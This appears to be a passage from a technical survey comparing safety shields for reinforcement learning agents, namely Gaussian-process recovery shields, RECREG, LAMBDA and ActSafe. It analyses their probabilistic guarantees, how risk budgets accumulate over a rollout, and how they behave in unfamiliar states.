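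| Backup policy | Designers supply it, with a region it never leaves | The agent learns it |
| Guarantee | Whole episode safe with probability $1-\epsilon$, if the processes are well calibrated | Whole episode safe with probability $1-\epsilon$, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Tests | Ten control tasks with measured states | Small environments; Seaquest and Safety Gym from images |
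| Main limit | Costly above about 20 state variables | Visits needed grow with the number of states; no proof that the image model is accurate enough |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the shield computes a Gaussian distribution for each future step and draws an ellipsoid around its mean. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the region that the backup controller never leaves. The shield uses a formula instead of sampling, so a stricter risk budget takes no extra time. Sampling would need about 46,000 rollouts per check to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.0001. The paper gives its budget as 0.00001 per step for most tasks, but the 46,000 figure and the stated safety levels match a budget of 0.0001.

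This guarantee combines the two kinds of statement. The ellipsoids use the Gaussian process's variance, so the step budget is a probability under the model. The proof adds the frequentist assumption that, with probability $1-\delta$, the model's errors stay within a multiple of its variance. It also assumes that the state's true distribution stays close to Gaussian throughout the rollout.

The size of an ellipsoid limits the risk of crossing one straight boundary at one step. A pole on a cart with upper and lower limits on four variables has eight boundaries, which makes 160 possible crossings over a 20-step rollout. With a risk budget of 0.0001 for each, the total risk could reach $160 \times 0.0001$, or 1.6%. The actual risk is usually much lower because most boundaries are far away, but the budget of 0.0001 does not by itself bound the risk of the whole recovery.

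At the end of training, the shield kept the agent safe on all ten tasks, with five runs each. Early in training, the agent violated the rules because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The shielded agent also earned less reward on some tasks. When the cart had to move at a target speed, it earned an average of 31, while an agent trained with a penalty earned 171 but stayed safe only 81% of the time.

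On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the agent's policy never acted. The robot still collected the full reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the small region in which it is provably safe. They built the controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, which would not be available for a robot with unknown dynamics.

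*RECREG* has three modes, with guarantees of different strength. If the designers know the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the agent estimates them from counts, it holds after enough visits. If the agent learns the risk directly without a model, it holds only in the limit of infinite training. All three guarantees assume that any unacceptable risk shows up within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a submarine whose oxygen runs out after a known time, but harder to justify for slow damage.

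The number of visits grows in proportion to the number of states, not to its square as in the 2023 theorem. But the step budgets are far smaller than the 0.09 margin of the Atari experiments. With the earlier example's budget of 0.0001 per step and a 30-step check, the inequality in the third row of the table above requires trying each action about 320 billion times in a state with four actions and four successors. This count is also far more than necessary, since *RECREG* mostly reached its target in small environments with far less data.

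For Seaquest, the step budget is 0.01 and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the budgets can add up to 270. The theorem requires a total no larger than the permitted risk, which is below 1, so the guarantee does not explain the low violation rate observed in the Seaquest experiments. A total risk of 5% would require a budget of about 0.000002 per step.

### Sampling world models from a posterior

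LAMBDA, a 2022 method from the same research group as ActSafe, applied Bayesian ideas to Dreamer-type world models. It samples several world models from an approximate posterior and trains the policy on the highest reward and the highest cost that any of them predicts. Like ActSafe, it is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

The samples add something that more rollouts from one model cannot. The Bayesian probability of a violation, given the data $D$, is

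$$P(\text{violation} \mid D) = \int P(\text{violation} \mid f)\; p(f \mid D)\; df \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{violation} \mid f_k),$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the sampled models. Take the car that has never driven on ice, whose single model gives a crash risk of 0.2%. If four of five posterior samples also give 0.2% but the fifth gives 50%, the average is about 10%. A shield with $\Delta = 0.05$ would then block the action, whereas 50,000 rollouts from the first model would still have let it through.

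This works only if the sample includes a model that predicts the danger. If models that predict a crash have 3% of the posterior probability, a sample of five models includes none of them about 86% of the time, and a sample of 100 includes none about 5% of the time. If the approximate posterior gives such models no weight, drawing more samples does not help.

In As and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments, LAMBDA had slightly higher reward than ActSafe but much higher costs. Since both methods use pessimistic cost estimates, the difference probably comes from something else, such as ActSafe's exploration phase or its more cautious optimiser, which is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the cost limit as long as the estimated costs are right.

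### Which statement survives in unfamiliar states

A frequentist guarantee from held-out data, such as a conformal limit, covers only situations like those in the calibration set, so it no longer applies when an agent reaches a state unlike its data. With visit counts, an unvisited state has a count of zero, which shows that there is no guarantee there, and the shield can block the action. Latent world models don't keep visit counts.

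A Bayesian model can give a probability for any situation, but far from the data that probability depends mostly on the prior. This can be useful if engineers chose the prior deliberately, for example by giving every unknown surface a 20% chance of being slippery. In a neural ensemble, the architecture and random starting weights take the place of a prior, and it is hard to tell what they imply about an unfamiliar surface such as ice.

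Of the statements in this section, only the calibrated-model bound limits the prediction error in states the agent has never visited, because it covers every state by definition. With a Gaussian process, the bound widens with distance from the data until the shield blocks every action, which is the right behavior when there is too little data to judge what is safe. The bound is valid only if the assumed kernel and norm are right, and the data cannot confirm that in unvisited states.

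For a neural ensemble, the bound can fail even with a large multiplier $\beta$. If feature collapse brings the spread $\sigma$ on an icy road close to zero, $\beta\sigma$ is also close to zero for any reasonable $\beta$, and the shield lets the car drive on.
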